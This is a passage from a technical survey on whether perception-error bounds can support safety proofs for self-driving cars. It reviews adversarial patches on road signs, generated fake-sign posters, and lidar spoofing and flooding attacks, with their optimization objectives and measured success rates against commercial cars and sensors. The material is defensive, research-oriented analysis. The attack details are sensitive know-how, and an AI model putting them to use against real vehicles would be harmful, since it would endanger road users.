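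*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this destroys the guarantee. The bound in the example is on errors in the model of the system's motion, not on perception errors, but the circular dependence is the same. The system has to keep a number x at or above zero. In the engineers' model, a positive command raises x, but it actually lowers x. During calibration the command is always negative, so x rises and every run is safe. The engineers then calculate a conformal bound from these runs and give it to a safety filter. When x is near zero, the filter applies a strong positive command to raise it, and this pushes x below zero. The resulting model error is twice the bound.

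One remedy is to freeze the controller before the final test. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* does this, certifying the finished controller on new runs from the distribution in which it will operate. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues instead update the controller in stages and limit how much the error can grow from one stage to the next. The condition S·Φ < 1 in the proof by Dean and colleagues has a similar purpose for perception. All three remedies address changes that the system itself causes, but an attacker's changes need not stay within any such limit.

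### From ordinary drives to attacked ones

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and Hota (2026) write that conformal safety guarantees "collapse" when the environment differs from the one in the data. A standard inequality shows how much of a guarantee remains after a given change.

The total variation distance between two probability distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event, as *Strategic Conformal Prediction* (2024) defines it. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. Call it a failure when the error exceeds γ at some point on a drive. Failure is one of the events that the definition covers, so its probability cannot rise by more than the distance:

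P(failure under attack) ≤ P(failure) + TV

Here TV is the distance between ordinary drives and drives under attack. If the ordinary failure rate is 0.1 per cent and TV is 0.01, the failure rate under attack is at most 1.1 per cent. If TV is 0.5, the limit is 50.1 per cent. As TV approaches 1, the limit approaches or passes 100 per cent and rules out little or nothing.

For the inequality, only the change in the distribution of errors matters, not its cause. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) makes this point about robots. Fog and an attacker are therefore equivalent if they change the errors in the same way. But engineers can recalibrate in fog, as Geng and colleagues in effect did with blur, while they cannot collect a representative sample of attacks that nobody has devised yet.

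Barber and colleagues improve on the basic inequality by measuring the distance between distributions of errors instead of distributions of images. This prevents harmless changes from weakening the guarantee. For example, a new billboard changes every image taken on a street, but if it doesn't affect the network's output, the errors stay the same.

The inequality does not help against an effective attack. Suppose γ fails on 5 per cent of ordinary drives, and an attack makes it fail every time. The probability of failure rises by 95 percentage points, so TV must be at least 0.95 and the limit is at least 100 per cent. Engineers could claim a small TV only if they already knew that the attack seldom works, which is what they wanted to learn from the inequality.

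*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) notes that no method can guarantee the target coverage under arbitrary changes, and that estimating the total variation distance is impractical without formulas for both distributions. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that their result is "meaningless" if the distance is extremely large. They suggest giving more weight to the recorded data that engineers trust most, such as recent data. On records of Australian electricity use, the coverage of ordinary conformal intervals fell far below the 90 per cent target for long periods, while the weighted version stayed close to it. Weighting works when conditions drift slowly, because recent data still resemble upcoming data, but no earlier drives resemble a new attack. Some newer versions of conformal prediction allow for an attacker, but only within a stated threat model.

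### Why rare errors can lie close to ordinary inputs

The inequality does not establish whether an attacker can find a failure in practice. If γ fails on one drive in a thousand, the harmful images could be very close to ordinary ones, as work on the geometry of high-dimensional spaces suggests, or they might all be bizarre scenes that are hard to reproduce.

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studies an artificial problem with known correct answers. The data are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere a point is on. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million random test points. By the 3/N rule, this supports an error rate of at most 1.5 in ten million.

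Gilmer and colleagues then searched for errors with a white-box attack that kept each point on its sphere. It found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two points in a random sample of 10,000 were 1.25 apart. Errors were therefore close to almost every point, even though they were extremely rare. Because the search never left the spheres, random sampling could in principle have produced the same errors.

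*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* applies a similar argument to noisy images. Suppose Gaussian noise changes each pixel value in an image by a random amount of typical size σ, and the network gets 1 per cent of the resulting noisy images wrong. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality then implies that at least half of the noisy images are within 2.33σ of an input that the network gets wrong.

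The figure comes from the arrangement that keeps errors as far as possible from the typical noisy image. This arrangement has a flat boundary between the errors and everything else. As in the result by Fawzi and colleagues, only a small part of the noise points straight at such a boundary, and that part follows a one-dimensional bell curve. One per cent of a bell curve lies more than 2.33σ above its centre. Any other arrangement of the same share of errors brings them at least as close.

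The noise is far longer than the harmful change, which has a length of 2.33σ. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, and the length of the noise is about σ times the square root of that number, or 388σ, which is about 167 times the length of the harmful change. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and σ is 0.1, the noise changes each value by about 0.1 and is plainly visible. The harmful change, spread evenly over the image, alters each value by about 0.0006, less than a fifth of one brightness step in an ordinary digital image. In three dimensions, the noise would be only about 1.7σ long, so there would be no such contrast.

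The theorem holds for any set E, so E can also be the set of images for which the perception error exceeds γ. Reducing the share of such images moves them away very slowly:

| Share of noisy images in E | Typical distance to E, at most | Clean trials needed to support this share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 4.75σ | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 6.00σ | 3 billion |

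Ten million times as much testing raises the limit by a factor of about 2.6. The limit is the greatest possible distance to the errors, so they may be closer.

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* compared five image classifiers with this limit and found them already close to it. For one photograph of a panda, 0.1 per cent of noisy copies received the label "miniature poodle". The noisy copies were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original, but a deliberate search found an image with the same wrong label at a distance of 0.189.

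### What critics answer

These theorems make assumptions about the data. Gilmer and colleagues assume points spread evenly over a sphere, and the noise result applies to images with Gaussian noise, unlike those a camera records on a clear day. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, calls the sphere result a warning about geometry, not a proof that robustness is impossible for real images. Real images may occupy a thin, structured part (a manifold) of the space of all possible images. The text concludes that the geometric argument alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

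Gilmer and colleagues' own results support this caution. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they constructed an artificial set of errors that contains 1 per cent of the images but lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. A real network with an error rate of 0.7 per cent had errors at an average distance of only 1.3. Geometry alone therefore does not force errors on handwritten digits to be so close, and a better network might keep them farther away. Even on the spheres, a simpler type of network learned to separate the data perfectly with enough training points.

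*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) gives a rival explanation. If the data lie on a low-dimensional manifold in a high-dimensional space, many directions lead away from it. Training teaches the network how to classify points on the manifold but not points slightly off it, and adversarial examples can lie in any of those directions. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) tested a similar idea on an artificial image problem. Restricting adversarial examples to the manifold reduced the number of adversarial errors by 90 per cent. Most of the remaining errors were close to the true boundary between the classes, where people also find the images difficult.

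The rival explanation, that harmful images lie off the manifold, is no more reassuring for γ. If it is right, ordinary drives will almost never include these images, however many drives the engineers record. An attacker can still leave the manifold, for example by putting a printed pattern on a road sign. A more useful objection is that these distances assume control over every pixel, and someone with a sticker or a lamp has much less control. Experiments are needed to determine whether such a person can produce the harmful images.

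### Attacks as a hazard with a frequency

Safety engineers account for many events they cannot prevent, such as burst tyres and lightning, by estimating how often each one occurs and including it in the total risk. It seems natural to treat attacks the same way.

If attacks affect a share λ of all drives, the total variation distance between ordinary drives and the mixture of ordinary and attacked drives is at most λ. The overall failure rate is therefore at most P(failure) + λ, even if every attack succeeds, where P(failure) is the failure rate on ordinary drives. With an ordinary failure rate of 0.1 per cent and attacks on one drive in 10,000, the total is at most 0.11 per cent.

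The weak point is the value of λ, because attackers respond to what they learn, whereas lightning does not become more frequent when a car becomes more vulnerable to it. If a pattern that defeats a popular car's camera appears online, attacks may go from zero to many within days, and nobody could have predicted this from a record of 3,000 drives without an attack. A successful defence lowers λ until someone finds a way around it. The next drive is not exchangeable with the recorded ones, because someone may have chosen its conditions in response to them.

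An average over all drives also does not show how attacks cluster. One altered sign on a busy road affects every passing car that uses the vulnerable network. The national failure rate might still be one drive in a million, while the rate among those cars is close to 100%. Because these failures are not independent, multiplying the failure rates of separate cars would greatly underestimate the chance that many fail at once.

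Frequencies can be useful even for deliberate acts. Insurers use past burglary rates to set premiums, which works reasonably well because many burglars act separately and their methods change slowly. If attacks on vehicle perception became as common as burglary, past rates could help a city or a manufacturer decide how much to spend on protection, but they would not show that the error stays below γ on a drive that someone has chosen to attack.

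### Safety and security standards

Car industry standards already separate the two kinds of risk. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality". This means hazards that arise when no component has broken but a function is not good enough for the situation, such as when a camera misses a pedestrian against a low sun. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver trusting an assistance system too much, but it excludes cybersecurity threats.

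Deliberate attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, a 2021 standard for cybersecurity engineering. Engineers who follow it identify what an attacker could damage, describe how an attack could proceed, and rate its impact and feasibility. Feasibility measures how easy an attack is, not how often it happens. In one of the standard's methods, engineers rate it by judging how much time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment the attack takes, and how good an opportunity the attacker needs. This avoids the problem with λ, because an attack can be easy even if nobody has tried it yet.

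The division makes sense because random failures and attackers call for different methods, but each standard supplies only part of the evidence for the single γ that a closed-loop proof needs. A team working under ISO 21448 can calculate a conformal bound from errors recorded in rain, glare and darkness, and leave out attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 lets a team rate a sticker on a road sign as a highly feasible attack without calculating how many metres of perception error it causes.

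## Printed patches on road signs

An adversarial patch is a printed pattern that an attacker optimizes to make a perception module fail and then places in the scene. Road signs are a natural target because they are unguarded and vehicles have to obey them. Researchers have tested patches on signs since 2017, first against networks they had trained themselves and later against commercial cars. Some now also study patches against driving models that use language, as in *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026).

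### Wrong labels and the bound γ

In the proof by Dean and colleagues, γ is a distance in metres, which can't describe an error of category such as mistaking a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Engineers could score a correct label as 0 and a wrong one as 1, but this would not give them a useful bound. Setting γ below 1 would mean assuming that the network never misreads a sign, and setting it to 1 would allow the network to misread every sign.

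Speed limits are numbers, so a misreading can be expressed as a numerical error, such as 50 km/h when the network reads 50 km/h as 100. This error may be large, because the network picks from a short list of labels and nothing guarantees that it will confuse a sign only with neighbouring values. If the network misses the sign altogether, there is no value to compare.

A perception contract suits signs better, since it lists the permitted outputs for each true state. The proof also needs a deadline for reading the sign. The braking car in the earlier example needs 43.3 metres to stop from 20 metres per second, so a proof that it stops at every stop sign could assume that it reads each sign correctly at least once before it gets that close, and then remembers it. This assumption is much weaker than a correct reading in every image, and an attacker has to hide the sign for the whole approach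 to break it. A proof that the car never brakes without a reason would also have to assume that the car never sees a stop sign where there is none.

### How an attacker optimizes a patch

A printed patch has to work in changing light as well as from many distances and angles. Printers cannot reproduce every colour, and the attacker controls the surface of the sign but not the background. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, combined these limits in one objective. The attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes

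λ‖M·δ‖ + NPS(M·δ) + E[ J( f(x + T(M·δ)), y* ) ]

The last term causes the misreading. In it, f is the network, y* is the label the attacker wants, such as a speed limit, and J measures how far the network's output is from that label. E is the average over many images x of the sign. Eykholt and colleagues photographed signs from different distances and angles and in different light, and added artificial changes, such as to brightness. T turns and resizes the patch to match the sign in each image.

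M is a mask that equals 1 where the patch may go and 0 elsewhere. It largely replaces the perturbation limit ε, although the first term still discourages large changes, and λ sets how strongly.

For each colour in the patch, the non-printability score (NPS) multiplies together the distances between that colour and all the colours the printer can produce. The product is zero if the printer can match the colour exactly.

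Researchers call the averaging step "expectation over transformation". A patch optimized for a single photograph can stop working when the camera moves or the light changes, so averaging favours patterns that work across the whole range of conditions. A patch can still score well on average while failing at some distances, which matters for cars that store the signs they have detected.

The attacker needs full knowledge of f to minimize the objective directly. Car makers keep their networks secret, so an attack on a commercial car usually relies on transfer, the tendency of a patch designed for a substitute model to work on the target.

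### From stop signs to a production car

Eykholt and colleagues tested their attack on a small network they had trained to distinguish 17 kinds of US road sign, which it did with 91 per cent accuracy. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 1.5 and 12 metres away. The network labelled it a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 images. They then filmed the sign from a car approaching at up to 20 mph (32 km/h), and the attack succeeded in 84.8 per cent of the frames they sampled.

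Some margins were narrow. At 1.5 metres and 15 degrees, the network was 39 per cent confident in the speed limit label and 30 per cent confident in the stop sign label. The set-up also favoured the attacker, since Eykholt and colleagues knew everything about the network and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With less exact cropping, the network gave the intended wrong label in 70 per cent of cases and any wrong label in 90 per cent.

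Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, objected that this was the wrong kind of network to attack, because a car needs a detector, which finds objects in a whole scene as well as labelling them. Lu and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same group's pictures and videos, and both recognized the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. They argued that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle. A detector also frames the sign a little differently each time, which could disrupt the pattern. They concluded that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that could fool a detector.

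Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, adapted the objective to YOLO v2, which considers 1,805 candidate boxes in every image. They replaced J with the highest stop sign probability in any box, so minimizing it pushes all the boxes towards the level at which the detector ignores them. Stickers hid a stop sign in 85 per cent of video frames indoors and 63.5 per cent outdoors, at distances of up to about 9 metres. Posters covering the whole sign hid it in 72.5 per cent of frames outdoors. The same posters fooled Faster R-CNN, which was not used in the optimization, in 85.9 per cent of frames indoors but only 40.2 per cent outdoors.

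*Seeing isn't Believing* (2018) added stronger hiding attacks on detectors, as well as appearing attacks, which make the detector report an object that is not there. It measured success as the share of video frames in which the attack worked, and similar averages over frames became standard. *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and Lu, 2022) attacked a sign reader based on the newer YOLO v5.

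Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019) attacked the sign reader of a production car in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*. They had no access to its network, so they trained their own on German speed limit signs and optimized altered signs to fool it. They used only shades of grey so that the changes would look like wear. To avoid printing hundreds of signs, they showed about 1,500 candidates on a television screen and tested photographs of the screen on a second network. About 100 passed, and they printed some at full size.

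They then drove the car past the printed signs at 30 to 70 km/h on a test track in the Negev desert. About 40 per cent of the signs fooled the car, and those that worked did so on almost every lap. These signs had passed a strict selection, so an average candidate would probably do much worse. But an attacker can select signs in the same way and needs only one that works.

The figure also depends on what counts as success. Morgulis and colleagues counted cases in which the sign reader froze for about a minute as successes. They counted an attack as a failure when the car showed no reading at all, because ignoring an altered sign is a reasonable response. If a safety proof assumes that the car reads every sign, a missing reading would also violate that assumption.

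### Thirty attacks on four commercial cars

Most studies that tested a commercial car tested only one. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the first large comparison in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at the NDSS security conference in 2025. They borrowed or rented four of five recent models: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. They do not disclose which four, and call them C1 to C4.

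Wang and colleagues tested three hiding attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs: the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, the attack from *Seeing isn't Believing*, and the attack from Jia and Lu. All three had transferred between models in earlier physical tests. None had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them with advice from the original researchers. On known models, two of the rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals and the third did better.

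The researchers optimized each attack against two known detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, which gave six altered versions of each sign. C1 reads only stop signs, C3 and C4 read only speed limits, and C2 reads both. The four cars therefore had five functions to attack, and testing each one against six versions gave 30 combinations.

The tests took place on the roof of a parking structure on sunny afternoons. For each combination, a driver approached the sign three times at 5 mph (8 km/h), starting about 50 metres away. The attack succeeded if the car failed to display a stop sign before passing it, or a speed limit sign on passing it, which is when the driver needed the information. All the cars displayed unaltered signs every time. They could not have taken the signs from a digital map, since the signs were there only for the test.

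| Car and function | Attacks that worked, out of 6 | Car remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 2 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 0 | Yes |

Of the 30 combinations, 28 had no effect in any run. The other two, both against the stop sign function of C2, worked in all three runs. The overall success rate was 6.67 per cent, while the original papers reported an average of 51.6 per cent for transfer to unknown models.

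The earlier figures also predicted poorly which attack would work. The attack by Jia and Lu had the highest reported transfer rate, at 89.8 per cent, but failed against every car. Wang and colleagues list a rate of 18.9 per cent for the stickers of Eykholt and colleagues, yet one of the two versions of these stickers hid the stop sign from C2 every time.

With only three runs per combination, three failures do not rule out a fairly effective attack. If the runs are independent, an attack that works 63 per cent of the time has a 5 per cent chance of failing all three. Wang and colleagues argue that more runs would probably give the same results, because each approach to the sign already gives the car many chances to detect it. More runs were also impractical, because thirty per test would have taken at least ten hours and the light would have changed.

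No individual car matched the average of 6.67 per cent. Four of the five functions resisted all six designs, while the fifth failed completely against two of them. An attacker who knows which car to expect can choose the design that works on it. Wang and colleagues also tried only one version of each design, whereas Morgulis and colleagues discarded more than 90 per cent of their candidates before printing. An attacker who tries more versions might therefore do better than these results suggest.

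### Cars that remember signs

Wang and colleagues think part of the gap between the cars and the earlier results comes from how the cars store signs. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one or three seconds, removed the sign and waited up to a minute before driving past where it had been. In every run, C2, C3 and C4 behaved as if the sign were still there. C2 kept displaying the stop sign until it had passed the spot, and all three cars displayed the speed limit once they had passed it. Ordinary object tracking keeps a detection for about three seconds at most. Wang and colleagues call the design spatial memorization because the car drops a sign after passing a particular place rather than after a set time.

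A car that stores each sign it detects needs only one correct reading as it approaches a sign, so a hiding attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign. An appearing attack has to succeed only once, because the car stores the false sign too.

Suppose the approach contains m such moments and the attack succeeds with probability f at each of them, independently of the others. Then

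- P(the sign stays hidden) = fᵐ
- P(a false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − f)ᵐ

The number of moments is m = d/(v·t), where d is the distance from which the car can detect the sign, v is its speed and t is the time it needs to store a sign. A car that travels at 15 metres per second and detects a sign from 30 metres away reaches the sign two seconds after detecting it. If it needs a tenth of a second to store a sign, there are 20 moments.

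| Success at each moment | Sign stays hidden for all 20 | False sign appears at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | practically never | 18% |
| 10% | practically never | 88% |
| 50% | one time in a million | over 99.9% |
| 90% | 12% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 82% | over 99.9% |

An attack with a 90 per cent chance of working at each moment hides the sign on only 12 per cent of approaches, while one with a 10 per cent chance makes a false sign appear on 88 per cent of them. To succeed on nine approaches out of ten, an attacker needs a success rate at each moment of 99.5 per cent to hide a sign, but only 11 per cent to make a false one appear.

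Assuming independence exaggerates the contrast. Successive images share the same light and printed patch and are taken from nearly the same angle, so an attack that works at one moment will probably work at the next. If each attack either worked at all 20 moments or failed at all of them, the 90 per cent attack would hide the sign on 90 per cent of approaches, and the 10 per cent attack would make a false sign appear on only 10 per cent. The true figures probably lie between these and the ones that assume independence.

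The success rate usually changes with distance, so Wang and colleagues divide the approach into n equal segments with rates f₁ to fₙ:

- Hiding: f₁^(m/n) × f₂^(m/n) × … × fₙ^(m/n)
- Appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)^(m/n) × (1 − f₂)^(m/n) × … × (1 − fₙ)^(m/n)

If a hiding attack always fails in one segment, the product is zero, however well the attack works elsewhere. The usual average over frames does not show this. Wang and colleagues reprinted the three hiding attacks, measured them outdoors on the models they were designed for, and calculated both the product and the average for speeds of 25 to 35 mph.

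| Hiding attack on a known model | Average over frames | Estimate with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Jia and Lu | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Across six models the attacker did not know, the average fell from 39.1 to 12.6 per cent. The appearing attack from *Seeing isn't Believing* showed the opposite pattern. It worked in a smaller share of frames than the same paper's hiding attack, but its estimated success with memory was 87.6 per cent on the known model and 64.2 per cent on unknown ones.

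However, spatial memory cannot explain all the failed attacks on the roof. All six altered stop signs failed against C1, even though it showed no spatial memory. C2, which does have it, was the only car against which any attack succeeded. Much of the gap may exist because the attacks transferred poorly to the cars' networks. Wang and colleagues call memory only a potential major factor.

The test's low speed probably also helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with about 3 seconds at 35 mph. By the formula for m, a car on the roof had seven times as many chances to store each sign as it would at 35 mph. A hiding attack that failed in the test could still work on a faster road.

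A closed-loop proof must also account for readings that come too late, which the formulas leave out. On its known model, the attack by Eykholt and colleagues hid the stop sign in practically every frame between 20 and 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames between 5 and 10 metres. Its estimated success is 6.6 per cent because a car would almost always store the sign at close range. However, with the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, a car at 35 mph (56 km/h) needs about 28 metres to stop. If it first read the sign at 20 metres, it would run the stop sign at about 36 km/h. The test would still count the attack as a failure because the car would have displayed the sign before passing it. A car that can read the sign from well beyond 30 metres might stop in time if the patch does not work that far away.

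Wang and colleagues did not test misreadings. If an attack makes a car read a 50 km/h sign as 100 km/h only some of the time, the limit the car displays depends on whether later readings replace the stored one. If they do, the car displays the last reading it made before passing the sign; otherwise, it displays the first.

### Edge patches and generated signs

Printed patches stay in place for days, so people may notice and remove them. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks on sign classifiers using infrared light, which drivers cannot see and which leaves no lasting trace. Two papers from late 2025 describe attempts to make printed patches less conspicuous.

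In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) confine the patch to a narrow ring along the edge of the sign. The ring matches the colours and texture around it and leaves the number or symbol in the middle untouched. In tests on image files, the attack had success rates of 80 to 92 per cent against four networks that the attacker knew.

In a limited physical test, Ji and colleagues printed altered signs on A4 paper and photographed them with a phone from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away. The attack worked on 78.3 per cent of the photographs with the network it was designed for, and on 43 to 52 per cent with three others. An A4 sheet is 21 centimetres wide, so from 1.5 metres it looks about as large as a full-sized US stop sign from 5 metres. A car has to read signs from much farther away, and the success rate was already falling with distance in this test. Ji and colleagues did not test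 the attack on a vehicle or a commercial sign reader. They also cropped the photographs before classifying them, which leaves the test open to the objection that Lu and colleagues raised in 2017.

Defenders have used similar close-range tests. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) put two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, covering about 19 per cent of its surface, and photographed it from four distances of up to 4.6 metres. Four ordinary networks read the sign correctly in 6 of the 16 cases, and versions trained with the paper's method did so in 12. The bars were optimized against other models, so a patch designed for the improved networks might cause more errors. A certified defence would guarantee that no patch of a given size could cause an error, and *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware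 Training* (2026) provides this guarantee for 53.5 to 60.0 per cent of its test images.

In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested an attack called DiffSign on commercial cars. Two of these researchers had also worked on the earlier test of four cars. DiffSign causes a car to detect a road sign where there is none. It uses a text-to-image model, which generates pictures from written descriptions, and adjusts the picture until a detector classifies it as a road sign. It also leaves out the features by which people recognize the sign, such as the word "STOP". The result can look like graffiti or a cartoon, and an attacker could put it on a billboard or the back of a van without touching a real sign.

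Ma and colleagues printed the pictures as posters 60 centimetres square and filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Across different angles, distances and light, the detector reported the false sign in 83.3 per cent of frames. The false 5 km/h limit was reported in more than 96 per cent of frames even at night, while the rate for the false stop sign fell from 85.4 per cent in sunshine to 47.8 per cent at night. Even at 47.8 per cent, a car that stores the signs it detects would almost certainly store a false one over 20 independent moments.

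For the commercial test, they drove two production cars past the posters ten times in each scenario, with the poster either in front of the car or off to the side. They cleared the cars' memory between runs. One car displayed a 5 km/h limit and the other a warning of children crossing. The overall success rate was 97 per cent.

This is far above the 6.67 per cent from the test of four cars, a difference in the direction expected from spatial memory. But the two tests used different attacks, signs and cars, so their figures are not directly comparable. The false speed limit also worked in nearly every frame on the known detector, so it may have depended little on the cars' memory. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that two cars and two kinds of sign may not represent other models. An observer in the back seat recorded what each car displayed, so the test did not show whether a car would slow down.

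The posters were only moderately inconspicuous. In a survey of 121 people, 21 per cent thought the generated pictures contained a real sign, compared with 90 per cent for genuine signs. Only 41 per cent thought they were likely to see such a picture in daily life.

Ma and colleagues tested the effect on driving only in simulation. A simulated car stopped for their false stop sign in all ten trials but never for those from earlier methods, including the one from *Seeing isn't Believing*. The detector recognized the earlier signs only at short range, which left the car too little time to react.

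## Lidar spoofing

Most attacks on a lidar corrupt the measurement itself, so the perception module starts from false distances, whereas a printed patch makes a network misread an accurate camera image. The lidar errors are in metres, which makes them easier to compare with γ than a misread sign, but many exceed any useful γ.

### Range from the time of an echo

A lidar works out the distance d to a surface from the delay Δt of the echo:

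d = cΔt/2

Here c is the speed of light, about 3 × 10⁸ metres per second. An error of 100 nanoseconds in Δt gives a range error of 3 × 10⁸ × 10⁻⁷ / 2 = 15 metres. Overestimating the distance by that much is enough to cause the 45 km/h crash in the braking example.

The receiver cannot easily tell an echo from other light of the same wavelength, so an attacker whose laser outshines the real echo can change the distance the lidar reports. The direction is harder to falsify because the lidar determines it from where the beam was pointed. In the attack model in *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa et al., 2023), a false point can only move along the beam.

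### Injecting and removing points

To inject a false object, an attacker has to time each false echo to match the lidar's pulses. Many older lidars scan in a fixed pattern, so a device that detects a few pulses can predict when the next ones will come. If the false echoes produce enough points in the shape of a car, the perception module detects a car on an empty road.

Sato and colleagues date the first lidar spoofing attack to 2015. It relayed the lidar's own pulses back to it and produced at least 200 false points, but the relayed light always arrived late, so the false object could not appear closer than the attacker's device. Later attackers predicted the pulses instead, and produced 10 points in 2017, 60 in 2019 and 200 in 2020. A real car just ahead returns about 2,000 points across 15 degrees of the lidar's view, so these attacks also had to exploit weaknesses in the detectors.

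Attacks that remove objects developed more slowly. In 2017, a strong continuous beam hid a 41 by 42 centimetre metal plate for less than four seconds. By 2023, attackers could give every point on an object a very short false distance. Most lidars discard points closer than a minimum distance, where measurements are unreliable, so the object disappears. This attack removed about 4,000 points, enough to hide a pedestrian.

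A γ large enough to cover both kinds of attack can prevent the car from moving at all. Suppose the braking car has a lidar with a range of 100 metres and treats "no obstacle" as a reading of 100 metres. A false or missing object can then cause an error of at most 100 metres, so a γ of 100 would cover both attacks. But the controller in that example brakes when the estimate falls to γ + 43.3 metres, which would be 143.3 metres. The lidar never reports more than 100 metres, so the car would always be braking.

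### Flooding the receiver

Sato and colleagues also tested an attack that doesn't require predicting when the lidar will send a pulse. The attacker sends pulses more often than the lidar does, so at least one false pulse arrives during every measurement. If the false pulses are a microsecond apart, the first one arrives at a random moment within a microsecond of the lidar's own pulse, and the reported distance can be anything from 0 to 150 metres. A point then has about a 1 in 150 chance of landing within half a metre of its true position.

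The attack breaks the object up into scattered points that a detector no longer recognizes. In one test, it hid five real cars for more than ten seconds from a detector used in Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software. The missing cars matter more to a safety proof than the random errors in individual points, so this is a hiding attack and has the same consequences for γ as removal.

Electromagnetic interference, like lasers, can disrupt a lidar. Security Boulevard's *PhantomLiDAR* (2025) describes research on five commercial lidars in which this interference injected or removed points and could switch the sensor off.

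### Randomized timing and pulse fingerprints

Most earlier attacks targeted a single lidar, the Velodyne VLP-16 from 2016. Sato and colleagues studied nine models. With better optics and electronics, they injected more than 6,000 points into the VLP-16's view, across more than 80 degrees. Points typically landed about 10 centimetres from their intended places, and the whole pattern shifted by about 35 centimetres between scans. This was accurate enough to draw a complete car in the point cloud.

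The attackers could arrange false points into a chosen shape only on the VLP-16. The slightly newer VLP-32c fires two pulses at once, and the attacker's beam is too wide to target each pulse separately, so false points always appear in pairs at the same distance.

More recent lidars have features that stop neighbouring lidars from interfering with one another, and these features also hinder attackers. With timing randomization, the lidar varies the moment at which it fires, so the attacker's prediction is wrong by a random amount. The variation in the Robosense Helios has a standard deviation of 5 nanoseconds, which scatters false points by about 0.75 metres. In the Livox Horizon it reaches 150 nanoseconds either way, or 22.5 metres. (Sato and colleagues list distances twice as large, which match cΔt without the division by two. Their simulations used the larger values and may therefore overstate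 the protection.)

A lidar with pulse fingerprinting marks its own pulses and rejects echoes without the mark. The Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement and probably uses the gap between them as the mark.

| Lidar | Protection | False points injected | Real points removed by flooding |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLP-16 | None | 6,523 | 5,358 |
| VLP-32c | Two pulses at once | 9,711 | 8,778 |
| Helios | Random timing | 3,203 | 4,108 |
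| Horizon | Random timing | 19,182 | about 19,200 |
| Intel L515 | Random timing | 321 | about 206,000 |
| Ouster OS1-32 | Random timing | 28 | 28 |
| XT32 | Fingerprint | 113 | 113 |

These lidars record very different numbers of points, so the counts are only a rough measure of how well each one resisted. Random timing did not prevent flooding, because flooding does not depend on timing. The OS1-32 did well because the researchers had no suitable laser for its unusual wavelength, and a better-equipped attacker might remove far more points.

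Whether false points become a false object also depends on the detector. In simulated scenes with a false car up to 14 metres ahead, five detectors trained on the same data detected it 80 to 100 per cent of the time without randomization. With randomization, the averages fell to between 16 and 34 per cent. Training data made an even larger difference. One type of detector still detected the false car every time when trained on the nuScenes data set, but the version that Apollo uses did so only 10 per cent of the time. The nuScenes version could recognize a car from as few as ten points, so it was easy to deceive with a false car but hard to stop from detecting a real one.

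Sato and colleagues then simulated Apollo driving towards a stationary car at 40 km/h. When flooding began 18 metres or more from the car, Apollo crashed in all ten trials with the VLP-16, the VLP-32c and the Helios. When flooding began at 10 metres, Apollo crashed in one of 30 trials. A car at this speed needs about 16 metres to stop, assuming the reaction time and braking of the earlier example, so Apollo had probably braked already by 10 metres. Apollo never crashed with the XT32.

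### An attack on a car at 60 km/h

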